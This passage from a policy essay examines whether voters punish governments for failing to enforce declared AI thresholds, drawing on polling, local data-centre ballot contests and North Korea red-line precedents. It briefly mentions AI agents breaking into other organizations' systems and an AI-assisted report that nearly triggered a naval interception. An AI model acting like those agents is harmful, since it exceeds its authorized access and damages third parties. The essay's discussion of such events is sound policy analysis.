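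| Cygnal | What drove your vote? | 1% | – |

The share of people who pick AI as a priority falls as polls force harder choices between issues. Pew let people call every issue on its list very important, and AI still came eleventh of 16. Navigator Research limited people to five choices. In Cygnal's poll, AI came last among the options. Cygnal is a Republican firm and has some reason to play down an issue on which the president was unpopular, but its result fits the pattern in the other polls. Similarly, most Americans called North Korea very or extremely important to them in 2017 when asked about it on its own, but it was not a main issue in the midterms a year later.

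When Cygnal asked which industries the victorious Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies. Many people would apparently welcome a crackdown, but almost nobody chose a member of Congress mainly for that reason.

In the same election, Mills reports, voters sided against data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a major factor. Seventy-six percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres.

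If voters treat data centres as a stand-in for AI, Cygnal's 1 percent understates how much AI matters to them. But the reasons people give are mostly local. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 adults for their reasons. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills, while 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers adjusted for party and ideology, but a single survey can't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

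In March, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group predicted that AI would be "background music" in the campaign, amplifying worries about the economy, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). That was about right for AI itself but understated the role of data centres. Unlike a capability threshold, a data centre has a specific location, neighbours who lose little by opposing it and, in 41 contests, a place on the ballot.

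### The case for indifference

An AI company could cross a declared threshold without causing an explosion or casualties, and it might announce the result in a technical document. Specialists would argue over the method, the government would promise to study it, and another company would release a new model the following week. Most voters would not know about it. Those who did would blame the government for inaction only if they decided that the test was sound, that it measured something dangerous and that the government should have acted.

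Low expectations would protect the government further. In January 2026, 63 percent of registered voters told Fox News they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, little changed since 2023 (Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026)). In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds said government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use. If Nomikos and Sambanis are right that people mainly punish apparent incompetence, a government loses less support by failing at something most people did not expect it to manage.

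Some of the damage may already have happened. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, and they have no approval left to withdraw. A president with a better rating would have more approval to lose.

The opposition would not automatically benefit if the government let an AI threshold pass. The Los Angeles Times reported that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better. A challenger who accused the government of ignoring its own threshold would need a believable plan to enforce it, including what would happen to AI products, investment and the US lead over China.

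### The case that AI would be different

Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026, though among people aged 30 and over most of the increase came in the first two years. AI has recently risen faster as a political priority. In December 2025, 7 percent of Navigator Research respondents put it among the five issues they wanted the president and Congress to focus on. That share rose to 11 percent the following August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. By then AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, and the heads of leading companies had called for a slowdown. If the news becomes calmer, the share naming AI a priority could fall as quickly as concern about North Korea did after 2017.

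AI could also harm voters directly, which North Korea's weapons never did. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 71 percent of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. If a model that had crossed a declared threshold helped criminals shut down hospitals or banks, journalists would look up what the government had promised.

The 2026 midterms show how voters treat a broken promise when they can feel its effects. Trump had promised to bring prices down, but inflation got worse, and people saw it on their grocery receipts. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press analysis, lists the unfulfilled promise among the reasons for the defeat. Voters would have been angry about prices without any promise, so nobody can say how much of the penalty was for breaking it. After an AI disaster, critics could likewise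 blame a government that had ignored its own threshold for both the harm and the broken promise.

Texas provides an example closer to AI. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", said in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, told voters that the pause was "in name only", and she won the election.

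Here a politician made a commitment, outsiders caught the government breaking it, and a rival campaigned on the breach. No challenger did the same to a president over North Korea. Abbott also faced a very bad year for Republicans, inflation hurt the party badly in Texas, and voters who wanted data centres may have disliked his change of mind. Still, the case shows that it is easy to accuse a politician of empty words when outsiders can check the permits and the government can fix the problem by no longer issuing them.

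Avoiding war was probably the best excuse presidents had for not enforcing their statements on North Korea, since voters who didn't want a war had reason to forgive them. A president who let an American company pass a declared AI threshold could not claim to have kept the peace. He could say he had protected jobs or the lead over China, but 86 percent of Americans say they support safety standards even if they slow AI development.

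AI safety also has organized and wealthy advocates. Public First, which Anthropic backs, spent more than $63 million on the midterms to support candidates who favour stricter rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, but many of them were in safe seats, so the win rates are weak evidence of which message voters preferred.

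Such groups can keep a crossing in the news after reporters have moved on, although groups on both sides spend money. In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. After that race, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future because the company's staff strongly objected. Most voters may overlook a crossing, but a small attentive group can still make inaction uncomfortable, as Congress did for Barack Obama with its North Korean sanctions law.

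### If a rival automated its AI research

Suppose a US president says in March that the United States will not accept fully automated AI research in China. In September, US intelligence officials conclude that a Chinese laboratory has fully automated its AI research.

Most voters would have seen at most a headline in March. The statement names no consequence, but that alone would not stop people who remembered it from punishing the president. In Trager and Vavreck's 2006 experiment, a president who said he would not tolerate an invasion and then did nothing still lost 15 points. But the respondents had just read his words, and many voters could forget a statement on a technical subject within six months.

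The evidence in September would reach the government before the public. Officials might infer it from intercepted messages or hear it from a researcher who had left the laboratory. They could keep it secret to protect their source, which would also spare the president from having the threshold crossed in public. If someone leaked it, Beijing could deny it or point to a scientist who still approved each experiment, and American experts would argue over whether one person signing forms counts as human involvement. Bill Clinton was in a similar position in 1993, when he said North Korea could not be allowed to build a bomb that it may already have had, so critics could not point to a particular day on which he had failed.

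The president would then need to respond visibly. He could tighten controls on chips and sanction the laboratory, much as the US went to the UN Security Council after each North Korean nuclear test. Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest that even a milder response than the one threatened can reduce the penalty from voters. The president could also say that, according to new intelligence, the system still needed human help. In the 2014 experiment by Levy and colleagues, a president who cited new information and had expert support did better than one who had stayed out from the start.

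A president might carry out the warning in secret by sabotaging the laboratory's computers. Voters cannot give him credit for an operation they don't know about, so he could enforce his red line and still appear to have ignored it. That would give him a reason to make the operation public, but publicity would put more pressure on China to retaliate.

If the president did little after China crossed the threshold, his critics would accuse him of weakness. Reporters would ask them whether they wanted to bomb Chinese data centres, and few politicians would say yes. It would be much easier to demand that American companies automate their own research faster, and this could be popular, since most Americans think the United States must stay ahead of China. Letting China cross the threshold might then lead to pressure on the president to let American companies cross it too. The North Korean case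 has no real parallel to this, because the United States already had nuclear weapons.

The effect on the president's overall approval would probably be too small to see. Even if every voter noticed the broken commitment and his rating on AI fell by 15 points, his overall approval would fall by less than four points, assuming the two moved in roughly the same ratio as when Trump's rating on North Korea rose. A single pair of polls could miss a drop that small.

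Voters might punish the president heavily if the Chinese laboratory's work later led to a disaster for Americans, but he might have left office by then.

Voters would probably punish the government more if an American company automated its research, because staff could speak to reporters, Congress could call the chief executive to testify, and critics could safely demand that the government enforce its own rule. The penalty would probably still be modest until someone was hurt.

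### Raising the price of inaction

Naming the consequence in advance would help. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, an explicit commitment raised the penalty from 15 points to 24. The consequence does not have to be drastic. In the earlier war example, a leader would carry out the threat only if the audience cost exceeded 9. If a government instead threatens to suspend sales of a company's model for three months, and doing so has a downside of 2, an expected benefit of 1 and no effect on its support, any audience cost above 1 is enough to make it follow through. The numbers in both examples are invented, but they show that a small threat can be believable even when the public barely cares, although it will also frighten the company less.

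If an independent body announced when an AI system crossed a threshold, voters would have the dated event they now lack. The body would have to publish its test and pass mark beforehand, so that neither the company nor the president could pick a convenient score later. Americans seem fairly open to the idea. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent included independent experts, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent AI companies. Still, fewer than half chose independent experts, and voters may not pay attention to an announcement. North Korea's nuclear test in February 2013 was not in dispute, yet 37 percent of Americans did not follow the news about it closely at all.

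A legal duty to act would depend less on voters' memories. If a statute required officials to act whenever the independent body reported a crossing, a president who did nothing would break the law as well as his promise. Congress reduced Obama's discretion over North Korea in this way in 2016. Doing the same for AI would be harder, because Trump opposes regulation and a bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. Democrats were on course for 54 seats, so they would need six Republicans and then either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, nevertheless thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than the industry's campaign money.

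The main objection to all three measures is that a leader who faces a larger political penalty for doing nothing is more likely to act recklessly. Fearon's model includes this danger, since two leaders who have both made it politically hard to back down can end up in a war neither wanted. Evidence about AI would often be uncertain, and a president under pressure to act might not wait for better evidence. A public promise to act, or a law that allowed no delay, would make it harder to stop a mistake like the AI-assisted report that led the US military to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship.

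Leaders who expected voters to punish them for an unenforced threshold might refuse to set one, or might give the testing body too little money to detect when it was crossed. Companies that feared a suspension would have reason to test their models less thoroughly or withhold the results.

The risk of escalation is much greater for a threshold aimed at a rival state than for one aimed at a company. A government that wrongly suspends a company's model can apologize and let sales resume, but it cannot undo a strike on a Chinese data centre. The war with Iran shows that a military operation can last much longer and cost much more than a president first projects.
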